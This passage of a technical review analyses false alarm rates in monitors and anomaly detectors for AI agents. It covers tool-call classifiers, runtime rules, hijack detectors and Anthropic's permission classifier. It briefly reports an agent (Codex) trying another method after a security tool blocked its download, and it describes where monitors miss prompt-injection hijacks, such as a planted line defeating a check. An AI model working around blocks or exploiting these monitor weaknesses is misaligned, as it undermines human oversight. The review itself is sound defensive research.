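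If "tens of millions" means 20 million, about 1 trajectory in 20,000 caused a moderate alert. This alert rate is only a rough guide to the base rate of misbehaviour, which would be lower without the deliberate tests and higher if the monitor missed cases. The monitor was a language model that judged the content of each trajectory, so the figure doesn't show how many trajectories an anomaly detector would have flagged as unusual. The alerts were about agents misbehaving on their own, whereas other companies might worry more about outsiders hijacking their agents.

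The monitor raised no alerts at the highest level in 20 million trajectories, which suggests that such cases occur in fewer than about 1 in 7 million. This estimate uses the rule that an event absent from N independent trials has a true rate below about 3/N, with 95 percent confidence. It holds only if the monitor would have recognized such a case.

If the true base rate is 1 in 20,000, an anomaly detector that catches every bad trajectory and flags 1 percent of the harmless ones would raise 1,000 true alarms and about 200,000 false ones over the five months. That is some 1,300 false alarms a day and a precision of 0.5 percent. The base rate is two and a half times the one Axelsson assumed for audit records in 1999, so the problem he described is not much easier with agents, at least at this company.

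There is still little research on what agents do through their tools. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 on agent security. Two thirds dealt with deceptive inputs, such as prompt injections, and only four (4.7 percent) dealt mainly with harmful actions, such as tool misuse.

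### The same tools with different arguments

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) is the closest counterpart to the system-call experiments. It tests whether an agent's sequence of tool calls reveals an attack, using recorded sessions in which agents worked with calendars, files, databases and web searches. The agents used these tools through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to software.

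The main collection had 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. In an attacked session, an attacker had changed what the agent sent to a tool, what the tool returned, or both. Zavrak trained classifiers on one of two kinds of information:

- Metadata consisted of the name of each tool, the length of its response and a number computed from the arguments, which shows whether two calls had the same arguments but not what they meant.
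- Content consisted of embeddings of the arguments and responses themselves.

He also divided the sessions into training and test data in two ways. A random division let the same task appear in both. In the stricter version, every task in the test was new to the classifier. These are the AUCs for one type of neural network:

| Information | Tasks recur | All test tasks new |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.90 | 0.64 |
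| Content | 0.99 | 0.89 |

On new tasks, detection from metadata was little better than guessing. Most of these attacks did not change which tools the agent called. For example, an agent calls the same email tool whether it sends a report to a manager or to a thief, and only the address differs. The masquerade experiments that recorded program names without arguments had the same weakness.

When tasks recurred, the metadata result rose by 26 points. Each task uses its own small set of tools, so Zavrak concluded that the classifier had learned to recognize tasks instead of attacks. An evaluation with recurring tasks would therefore make a monitor look useful even if it fails on new tasks.

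Content was a better signal, but it too was less reliable on new tasks. An AUC of 0.992 means that the classifier ranked a harmless session as more suspicious than an attacked one in 0.8 percent of pairs. On new tasks this happened in 10.9 percent of pairs. This is some of the best evidence available about unfamiliar legitimate work, because every harmless session in the stricter test came from a task that the classifier had not been trained on. However, the result does not measure false alarms alone, because the attacks also came from new tasks and some may have become harder to recognize.

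Which classifier was used mattered less than what information it was given. The best neural network caught 77 percent of attacked sessions and flagged 11 percent of harmless ones. An older method, which combines many small decision trees, caught 93 percent and flagged 7 percent. About 99 percent of its alarms would be correct in the test, where attacks were far more common than harmless sessions. If only 1 session in 20,000 were attacked, about 1 alarm in 1,500 would be correct.

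All of these classifiers learned from labelled attacks, so they are not anomaly detectors in the strict sense. Zavrak also tried training a network on harmless sessions first and adding the labels later. With content, this did about as well as using labels from the start when labels were plentiful, and usually worse when they were scarce. With metadata, it scored 0.51.

Attacks that changed only the arguments the agent sent to a tool were the hardest to detect. In one run, the network caught 37 percent of them, compared with 87 percent of attacks that changed both the arguments and the responses. Replacing one file path with another changes an embedding only slightly, even if the new path leads to the company's database.

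Even the content results may be too good. The harmless sessions came from eight language models, but all the attacks came from one, glm-4-flash, so a classifier could have detected attacks by recognizing that model's writing style. Zavrak checked that metadata did not identify the model, but could not rule out this shortcut for content. On a second collection, with shorter sessions and a much greater variety of tools, the same kind of network caught only 64 percent of attacks and flagged 26 percent of harmless sessions.

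### Learning an agent's normal workflow

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, came closer to classical anomaly detection, because their system builds its profile from normal runs. It works in three steps:

1. It learns the order in which an agent normally calls its tools, and which tools can change places without affecting the result.
2. It splits each run into short stretches that follow this order. A language model then summarizes the conditions under which each stretch normally occurs, for example that knee or arm pain leads to a referral to orthopaedics.
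3. It flags a new run if a stretch has not occurred before, or if a familiar stretch occurs under the wrong conditions.

The second check matters because an attack can use a familiar sequence of tools. For example, an agent that sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic may call its normal tools in their normal order.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on two simulated agents, one that directs patients to hospital departments and one that submits purchase requests. The published precision, hit rate and accuracy together imply that half of the test runs were abnormal, and they also make it possible to calculate the false alarm rates:

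| Language model in the system | Clinic: hit rate | Clinic: false alarm rate | Purchasing: hit rate | Purchasing: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 93% | 36% | 71% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94% | 16% | 86% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97% | 9% | 93% | 12% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97% | 8% | 93% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 3% | 93% | 7% |

These are good results for a monitor that was not trained on attacks, though all five models are old. The false alarm rates vary widely, and the same model can do well on one agent and poorly on the other. Even at the lowest rate, only about 1 alarm in 220 would be real if 1 run in 20,000 were abnormal.

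Splitting the runs into short stretches greatly reduced false alarms. Without it, the clinic version based on GPT-OSS-120B would have flagged about 74 percent of harmless runs instead of 8 percent, and the one based on DeepSeek-V3 about 49 percent instead of 3 percent. A patient with two complaints can go to orthopaedics or psychiatry first, and a profile of whole runs handles such harmless variation poorly. Liu and colleagues found that the model also wrote muddled rules when it had to summarize several referrals at once. Forrest and her colleagues used short sequences of system calls for a similar reason.

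The two simulated agents are more like the mail and printing programs of the 1990s than like a coding agent, because each does one job in a fixed series of steps. The harmless runs in the test were further examples of the same jobs, so the false alarm rates don't cover legitimate work of a new kind. The system's definition of abnormal would include such work if it required a new sequence of tools. The definition also includes harmless faults, such as a tool that sends a patient with a cough to psychiatry, so a correct detection isn't necessarily an attack.

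The researchers also tried the system on an agent that a technology company uses to look for security flaws. The company's red team planted 140 disturbances in the agent's usual five-stage sequence, and the system detected 132, a hit rate of 94 percent that doesn't account for false alarms. In one attack, a hidden payload in a public repository made the agent write its report before it had finished checking the code. No step contained an obviously malicious command, so a monitor that examined the steps one at a time would probably have missed the attack.

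### Where 66.7 and 29.3 percent come from

Two recent papers on monitoring agents cite much higher false alarm rates, 66.7 percent in Zavrak and 29.3 percent in the other. Neither rate comes from a monitor that learned an agent's normal behaviour.

The 66.7 percent comes from *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2026). Del Rosario fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion parameters on security material, then tested it by having it label 30 logs of agents' activity as benign, suspicious or malicious. Half of the logs were harmless, and the model labeled 10 of those 15 malicious. With so few logs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 42 and 85 percent.

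The model's mistakes involved routine work. One job queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, and the model classified it as data theft. It also classified a check of free disk space as an attempt to exhaust the computer's resources, and a standard process for testing and releasing software as an attempt to gain more privileges.

The labels were useless for telling malicious logs from harmless ones. The model called 60 percent of the malicious logs malicious, compared with 67 percent of the harmless ones. It labelled all the others suspicious and none benign. Yet the same model had correctly answered 74 percent of the multiple-choice questions in a security test, so knowing about attacks did not enable it to recognize ordinary work.

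Del Rosario blamed the training data, estimating that about 90 percent of it concerned attacks. He then told the model that most company workflows are harmless and showed it one harmless and one malicious example, but the results did not change. He proposed retraining it with equal numbers of harmless and malicious workflows.

The 29.3 percent figure is from *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* by Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026). They wrote five general rules in a formal logic for events over time. Each rule requires prior approval for a type of risky action, such as deleting data, making a payment or sending information to an outsider. They applied them to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public test in which agents use simulated services while attackers try to mislead them with planted instructions.

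The rules flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs, which gives the 29.3 percent. They also flagged 70.1 percent of the attacks that had succeeded. The rates depended heavily on the agent's job:

| Type of task | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

AgentDojo's records do not include approvals, so a rule that requires an approval before a payment flags every payment. An agent that works for a bank's customers makes payments routinely. The rule's hit rate is high almost entirely because it flags nearly everything. Under the odds formula, an alarm in a banking run multiplies the odds of an attack by only about 1.2 (97.4/79.2).

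Kekatos and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the missing records rather than to the logic, which seems right. Rules that could use more of the history did better, for example by checking where the agent had found the recipient of a payment. But an attacker may be able to write into that history. One planted line defeated a simple version of this check in 94 to 99 percent of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Requiring the recipient to come from a genuine lookup stopped this attack without adding false alarms.

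In 52 percent of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful action, typically one tool call earlier, so the rules could have given some warning. In another 18 percent, a rule fired only at the harmful action. A system that waited for three alarms before intervening would have been too late for many of these attacks.

### A change that makes an action unsafe, and one that does not

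*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026), which cites the 29.3 percent, also reports a more instructive measurement of its own. It studies agents that manage computer systems through actions such as restarting jobs, deleting files and changing access rights. An agent reads the state of the system, plans an action and then carries it out, but the state may change in between.

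Suppose an agent reads that a copy of some data has passed its checks and is ready for release. Before the agent acts, somebody changes the copy's record. The release is still safe if the change only adds a note for the auditors, but not if it records that the copy failed a new check.

Zheng and colleagues created pairs of such changes for 16 kinds of operation on a PostgreSQL database and compared several safeguards. Without any safeguard, 45 percent of all actions in the test were unsafe. The three safeguards below prevented every unsafe action that involved the conditions the researchers had listed in advance, but they differed greatly in how many safe actions they blocked. The researchers then added five hazards that were not on the list:

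| The safeguard blocks the action if | Safe actions blocked after a harmless change | Unlisted hazards blocked, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| anything in the system has changed | 100% | 3 |
| the record in question has changed | 80% | 3 |
| a listed safety condition no longer holds | 0% | 0 |

None of these safeguards is an anomaly detector, but the contrast between them is close to the one between anomaly detectors and signature rules. Blocking every change stops harmless work but also prevents some accidents that nobody anticipated. Checking the listed conditions lets through all the harmless work, but also every hazard not on the list, such as an approval that expired after the agent had read it. The percentages come from scripted changes, so they do not predict how often a real agent would be interrupted.

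In one of the five hazards, another job starts to use a file just before the agent deletes it. Zheng and colleagues added a check for such uses. It worked if the other job had already registered its use of the file, but failed in all 100 trials in which the two operations overlapped. They prevented the overlap only by making both operations wait for the same lock, so the safeguard required both a better rule for the agent and the other job's use of the lock.

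## Which false-alarm problems carry over to AI agents

Almost no one has tested a detector that learns only from normal behaviour on the shell commands of AI agents. Much of the evidence below therefore comes from related tools, such as classifiers trained on labelled attacks and language models that judge an agent's actions. Where no measurements exist, the comparison with older work is an inference.

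### Hijacked sessions are rare

Axelsson's argument applies unchanged to agents, with sessions in place of audit records. If a company's agents complete 10,000 sessions a day and an attacker hijacks one, a detector that catches it and has a false alarm rate of 1 percent will also raise about 100 false alarms. For half of its alarms to be real, the detector could flag only one harmless session in 10,000. The hijacking rate of 1 in 10,000 is invented, but it is higher than the 1 in 20,000 that OpenAI's alert counts suggest.

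Test sets usually hide the problem because so many of their samples are attacks or anomalies. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations and found that the share ranged from 16 to 86 percent. They also tested their own detectors. One, which used the names of the tools an agent called and features such as session length, had a respectable AUC of 0.879 but flagged 19 percent of harmless sessions at the chosen threshold. If 2 percent of sessions were hijacked, 7.6 percent of its alarms would be real. If 1 in 10,000 were hijacked, only about 1 alarm in 2,500 would be real.

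The false alarm rate also depended on which harmless sessions were in the test. The detector flagged 12 percent of ordinary sessions and 39 percent of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are hard to tell from attacks.

A language model that judges the content of a run can do much better than simple rules. In *StepShield* (2026), such a judge caught 95 percent of rogue runs and flagged 5.6 percent of harmless ones, compared with 78 percent for a set of fixed patterns. With 8.1 percent of the runs rogue, 60 percent of the judge's alarms were correct. If only one of 10,000 daily sessions were hijacked, however, it would still raise about 560 false alarms a day.

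Low base rates are less of a problem when a company is looking for ordinary failures, which are more common than hijackings. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) looked for runs in which an agent left its task unfinished without reporting an error. At a false alarm rate of 10 percent, they calculated a precision of 25 percent if 1 run in 20 failed and 6 percent if 1 in 100 did.

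### Long sessions multiply false alarms

If a detector scores each command separately, a long session gives it many chances to be wrong. With a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent per command and independent errors, the share of harmless 200-command sessions that raise at least one alarm is

```
1 − 0.999^200 = 0.18
```

or about 18 percent. That is some 1,800 of the company's 10,000 daily sessions. To flag only 1 percent of them, the detector would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 20,000 commands.

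False alarms add up over a task, even a short one. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested programs that scan the text returned by an agent's tools for planted instructions. One program flagged 30.1 percent of harmless outputs and would have stopped 69.1 percent of harmless tasks. Another flagged 0.9 percent of outputs and would have stopped 3.1 percent of tasks. If errors were independent, that lower rate would stop 84 percent of harmless tasks with 200 outputs each. Real errors may cluster, in which case fewer tasks would have an alarm.

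A detector that monitors system calls needs an even lower false-alarm rate per event. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded about 3,500 events in an average agent session. To keep false alarms to 1 percent of sessions, a detector that judged each event separately could raise only about one false alarm per 350,000 events.

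Agents make it easier to use the session as the unit of detection. King and colleagues ran each session in its own container, an isolated environment that starts and ends with the task, so they knew which session every event belonged to. A person's login, by contrast, may last for days and cover several unrelated jobs. Even with agents, though, detection based on whole sessions gives a result only after the work is done.

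### An update can change every agent at once

People's habits change at different times, so one employee's new project mainly affects that employee's profile. But when a model is updated, all the agents that share it can change their behavior the same day.

Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, measured such differences in a collection of 143,209 runs. They gave successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus the same 110 programming tasks and the same harness, the software that provides a model's tools and carries out its commands:

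| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File reads that used `sed -n` | 6.9% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 57.7% |
| Test runs that used `pytest -q` | 22.7% | 71.7% | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| Actions per task | 47.2 | 42.8 | 33.2 | 47.6 |

The first command prints selected lines of a file, and the second runs a program's tests with brief output. Neither is suspicious in itself. A detector that only checks whether a command has occurred before would accept both after the update to Opus 4.7, but one that compares frequencies could treat the sudden rise in `sed -n` as a sign that someone else was issuing the commands. Nobody has measured how many false alarms such an update causes, but they would probably come all at once from agents across the company.

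The harness also affects which tools an agent uses. Opus 4.7 made 37 percent of its edits with a built-in editing tool in a general-purpose harness and 92 percent in Claude Code. Users may not notice when a harness changes. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Paixão, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents send their models instructions and tool definitions that users mostly don't see, and that these change between releases.

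Some changes have little effect. Naagarajan and Streif built a profile from an agent's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it works. For each step of a run, they measured how far those numbers were from their averages in successful runs:

```
step score = √( average of ((activation − mean) / standard deviation)² )
```

Naagarajan and Streif scored each run by its highest-scoring step. When they made the agent's choices more random but kept the old profile, the AUC fell only from 0.818 to 0.793. A new profile raised it to 0.814. A different model would probably be a bigger change, and its activations might not be comparable to the original model's.

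A company can prepare for a new model as it would for an upgrade of a mail program, by running the new version on a set of old tasks before release and building a new profile from the results. In Naagarajan and Streif's tests, a profile from as few as five successful runs worked nearly as well as one from 21. The new profile would cover the agent's changed behavior on old tasks, but not tasks that are new to the company.

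### New tools and new kinds of work

Abbasi and colleagues came close to measuring false alarms on unfamiliar legitimate work. They trained detectors on sessions from four fields, such as email and banking, and tested them on a fifth with entirely different tools. The detector that combined tool names with general features flagged 12 to 32 percent of harmless sessions, depending on the field, when it had trained on that field, and 50 to 72 percent when it had not.

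Much of the increase came from the unfamiliar tool names. In another test, the researchers left the work unchanged but hid the names of all the tools, as if an update had renamed them. A neural network that read the sequence of tools flagged 74 percent of harmless sessions, up from 4.5 percent. At the company with 10,000 daily sessions, false alarms would rise from 450 to about 7,400 a day.

Hiding some tool names at random during training largely solved this problem, keeping the false alarm rate between 5 and 7 percent however many names were missing. A detector that used the full content of each step, including tool names, also worked better in new fields. Its false alarm rate rose from 0.1 percent to between 5 and 11 percent in three of the five new fields, but it missed many more attacks in the other two. Unfamiliar administrative work by an agent therefore still causes false alarms,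 although better features can reduce them.

Harmless oddities differ more between people and agents. Agents probably make fewer typing errors than people, though these studies did not measure that. But agents write long commands. In Badertdinov and Golubev's data, GPT-5.6 Sol made 72 percent of its edits by running short Python scripts written directly into the command. A detector that adds up surprise over a whole line is likely to give such commands high scores.

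### The right agent doing the wrong thing

The masquerade experiments tested whether somebody else's use of an account could be detected. This is still useful if a thief connects a different agent with a stolen password, and an agent's habits can help to reveal the switch. Badertdinov and Golubev used eight measures of working style to identify which of 111 combinations of model and settings had produced a run. They were right 85 percent of the time, even on unfamiliar software projects, compared with less than 1 percent for guessing, though differences in the mix of tasks may have helped. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) also reports recognizable habits, but a model trained on another model's runs acquired some of that model's habits.

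A hijacked agent is a different problem because it still uses the model, account and harness the company expects. It may go on reading files and running tests as usual while it works for an attacker. Canale and Soulis point out that agents act with their user's rights, so whether an agent is authorised depends on company policy and cannot be determined from its behaviour. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), a proposal for agents on supercomputers, adds that an agent must stay within its authorised task as well as have a valid identity. A monitored party may also disguise harmful work as ordinary work.

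### More like a program or more like a user?

System-call detectors worked best on programs with one narrow job. An agent with shell access does a wide range of work, like a user, but its behavior can be as consistent as a program's until its next update. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) stress in *Agent System Operations* that program logic largely determines what traditional software does, while an agent depends on a probabilistic model and chooses its tools as it goes.

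King and colleagues' recordings of 4,047 sessions suggest that general-purpose agents are too varied for the old methods. Some sessions were harmless, and in others the agent faced or carried out an attack. On the most informative system-call measurements, the median harmless session looked like the median malicious one, and only the extreme values helped separate the two groups. The standard rules of the monitoring tool Falco had an AUC of about 0.57, little better than guessing. A neural network of the kind Kim and colleagues had used on system calls also did worse than the study's main detectors.

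The system calls did contain evidence of attacks. A language model that King and colleagues trained on labelled sessions reached an AUC of 0.92 on attack families missing from its training data. But it depended on examples of other attacks, which a profile of normal behaviour doesn't include.

Some detectors also learned patterns specific to the harness. When King and colleagues switched to a different model and harness, three of the four detectors they tested still worked fairly well, but the AUC of the fourth fell to 0.66. They traced the drop mainly to its count of files in `/tmp`, a directory for temporary files. Claude Code had written files there in every original session, while the new harness kept its results in memory and often wrote none.

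Giving an agent a narrower job should make its behaviour less varied, like a mail program's. *Attestation is All You Need* tested rules for supercomputing agents on harmless workflows, such as a seven-step machine learning job, and reported no false alarms. The tests were small, and permitted behaviour was specified in advance rather than learned. Specialised tools can also narrow what an agent does in the shell. According to *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025), the agent MASAI had many such tools and used the shell almost entirely to run Python files. OpenHands had fewer and relied on the shell more, whichever language model it used.

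An agent that can only copy one named database to one named server would be even easier to profile, but the detector would also have to check the commands' arguments.

### Do language models find each other's commands ordinary?

A detector based on perplexity could have a further problem with agents. If language models tend to choose similar words, one model might find another's commands unsurprising, including harmful ones. This is a hypothesis. None of the studies here measured it on shell commands, but there is indirect evidence from other kinds of text:

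- *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) found that two language models gave lower perplexity to answers written by models than to answers written by people.
- *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three models rewrite personal stories and scored the results with an older model, GPT-2. Rewriting by GPT-5.4 lowered the average perplexity from 22.8 to 17.7, while the reductions for Claude and Gemini were 9 and 4.5 percent.
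- Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, found that perplexity-based methods could separate model-written code from human-written code with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.82 across four code-writing models. The methods were unsuitable for short pieces of code, and most command lines are short.

If the hypothesis is correct, a threshold set using people's commands would raise fewer false alarms about agents but miss more of their harmful commands. The opposite could happen with a model trained only on one company's human command histories, where the options an agent uses most might be rare. A direct test would have people and agents do the same harmless and harmful tasks, then compare the perplexity of their commands.

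### Judging a command against the task

The biggest advantage of monitoring an agent is that its instructions are often on record. Unlike a shell log, an agent's transcript usually begins with what the user wanted. Take the two commands from the opening example, which archive a database and copy the archive to 10.0.4.17, under three invented instructions:

| Instruction to the agent | Archiving the database | Copying it to 10.0.4.17 |
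|---|---|---|
| "Move the database to 10.0.4.17." | Fits the task | Fits the task |
| "Back up the database." | Fits the task | Unclear, because the user named no other machine |
| "Find out why the website is slow." | Hard to justify | Hard to justify |

A detector that doesn't have access to the instruction would have to give the commands the same score in all three rows. If a monitor can use the instruction, it can clear the migration even though nobody has run those commands on the server before.

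He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, tested how much knowing an agent's task improves detection. They built cases in which an agent used only legitimate tools but strayed from its user's request. The best measure of single steps had an AUC of 0.73. Language models that judged whether the run had stayed within the agent's role, goal and evidence had AUCs between 0.97 and 0.99. The test favours the second approach because the researchers chose attacks whose separate steps looked harmless. However, those attacks are also the hardest to detect from an ordinary command log.

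Anthropic uses the user's instructions to decide whether Claude Code may run a command. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a language model is given the user's messages and the agent's actions and applies more than twenty rules, such as one against sending data to a service the user never mentioned. The model wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real tool calls from the company's staff. A version that was not given the user's messages missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

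The system let through 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A monitor could make the same mistake by treating "Back up the database" as permission to copy the archive anywhere.

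Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that uploading code can be routine or a theft depending on where it goes, so the monitor now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. In the database case, someone would have to tell the monitor that 10.0.4.17 belongs to the company. If the user had written only "the new server" and the agent had looked up the address, the monitor would not see the result of that lookup, because Anthropic hides such results in case they contain an attacker's instructions.

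Checking an agent's actions against the user's request does not remove the base-rate problem. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves that request. Unlike their own detectors, it still worked on a second collection of sessions without new training. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, it caught 88 percent of hijacked sessions in one collection. It flagged 3.8 percent of harmless sessions in that collection and 31 percent in the other. At the company's 10,000 sessions a day, those rates would mean roughly 380 or 3,100 daily false alarms for a single hijacking.

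The instruction is also only as trustworthy as the person who gives it. An intruder using an administrator's account could ask the agent to move the database, and every command would fit that task.

A company can sometimes also rerun an agent's task, which is rarely possible with a person. It could restore a copy of the server, remove a suspicious web page from what the agent reads, and see whether the agent still copies the database. One repeat would not be enough, because agents vary from run to run. Badertdinov and Golubev compared sets of runs by the same agent in pairs, and at least one of six measures differed by their statistical test in 31 percent of the comparisons.

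### What a false alarm costs

Canale and Soulis estimate that a security analyst spends a few minutes on each false alarm. If the company's detector wrongly flags 0.1 percent of two million daily commands, that is 2,000 commands across 1,800 sessions. Reviewing each session for five minutes would take analysts 150 hours a day. If the system instead blocks each flagged command and tells the agent to find a safer way, the agents make 2,000 retries a day.

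Anthropic's system works in the second way. A false alarm usually leads to one retry, and the system escalates to a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. At a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent, a session of 200 tool calls would have fewer than one needless block on average. Gusto, a company that uses the system, reported at least one block in about 10 percent of its sessions, though some of those blocks may have been correct.

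Retries can be disruptive. If an agent has shut down a database to copy it, the database stays offline while the agent waits. An agent may also respond to a block by trying another method, as Codex did when Sophos stopped its download, and so cause more alarms. Anthropic tells its agent not to work around a block.

People who approve actions one by one soon pay less attention. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers rejected it, while the automatic monitor blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers caught about 17 percent early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was testing its own product. The decline still fits Axelsson's expectation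 that people stop responding when most warnings are false.

### The verdicts

| Problem | With AI agents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks are rare | Carries over unchanged | The arithmetic is the same. Tests have measured high false alarm rates, but the true rate of hijacking is uncertain. |
| One session contains many events | Gets worse in long sessions, though sessions are easier to separate | Measured on short tasks and calculated for long ones |
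| Normal behaviour drifts | Changes form, because an update can affect every agent at once | Changes in habits are measured. The resulting wave of false alarms is inferred. |
| Legitimate work can be new | Carries over | Measured with new tools and new fields of work |
| Harmless commands can look odd | Changes form, with more long scripts and probably fewer typing errors | The scripts are measured. The decline in typing errors is inferred. |
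| Somebody else may be using the account | Changes form, because a hijacked agent is still the same agent | Recognizable habits are measured. Their survival after a hijacking is inferred. |
| Varied work is harder to profile than a narrow program | Carries over for general agents and eases for restricted ones | Measured for general agents, with only small tests of restricted ones |
| A language model may find harmful commands unsurprising | May get worse when another model writes the commands | A hypothesis, with indirect evidence from prose and code |
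| The log does not record a command's purpose | Eases when the monitor can see the user's instruction | Measured, but many false alarms remain |
| Each false alarm takes time | Eases when the agent can safely try again | Reported by Anthropic about its own product |
| People stop heeding frequent warnings | Carries over | Measured in Anthropic's study of paid testers |
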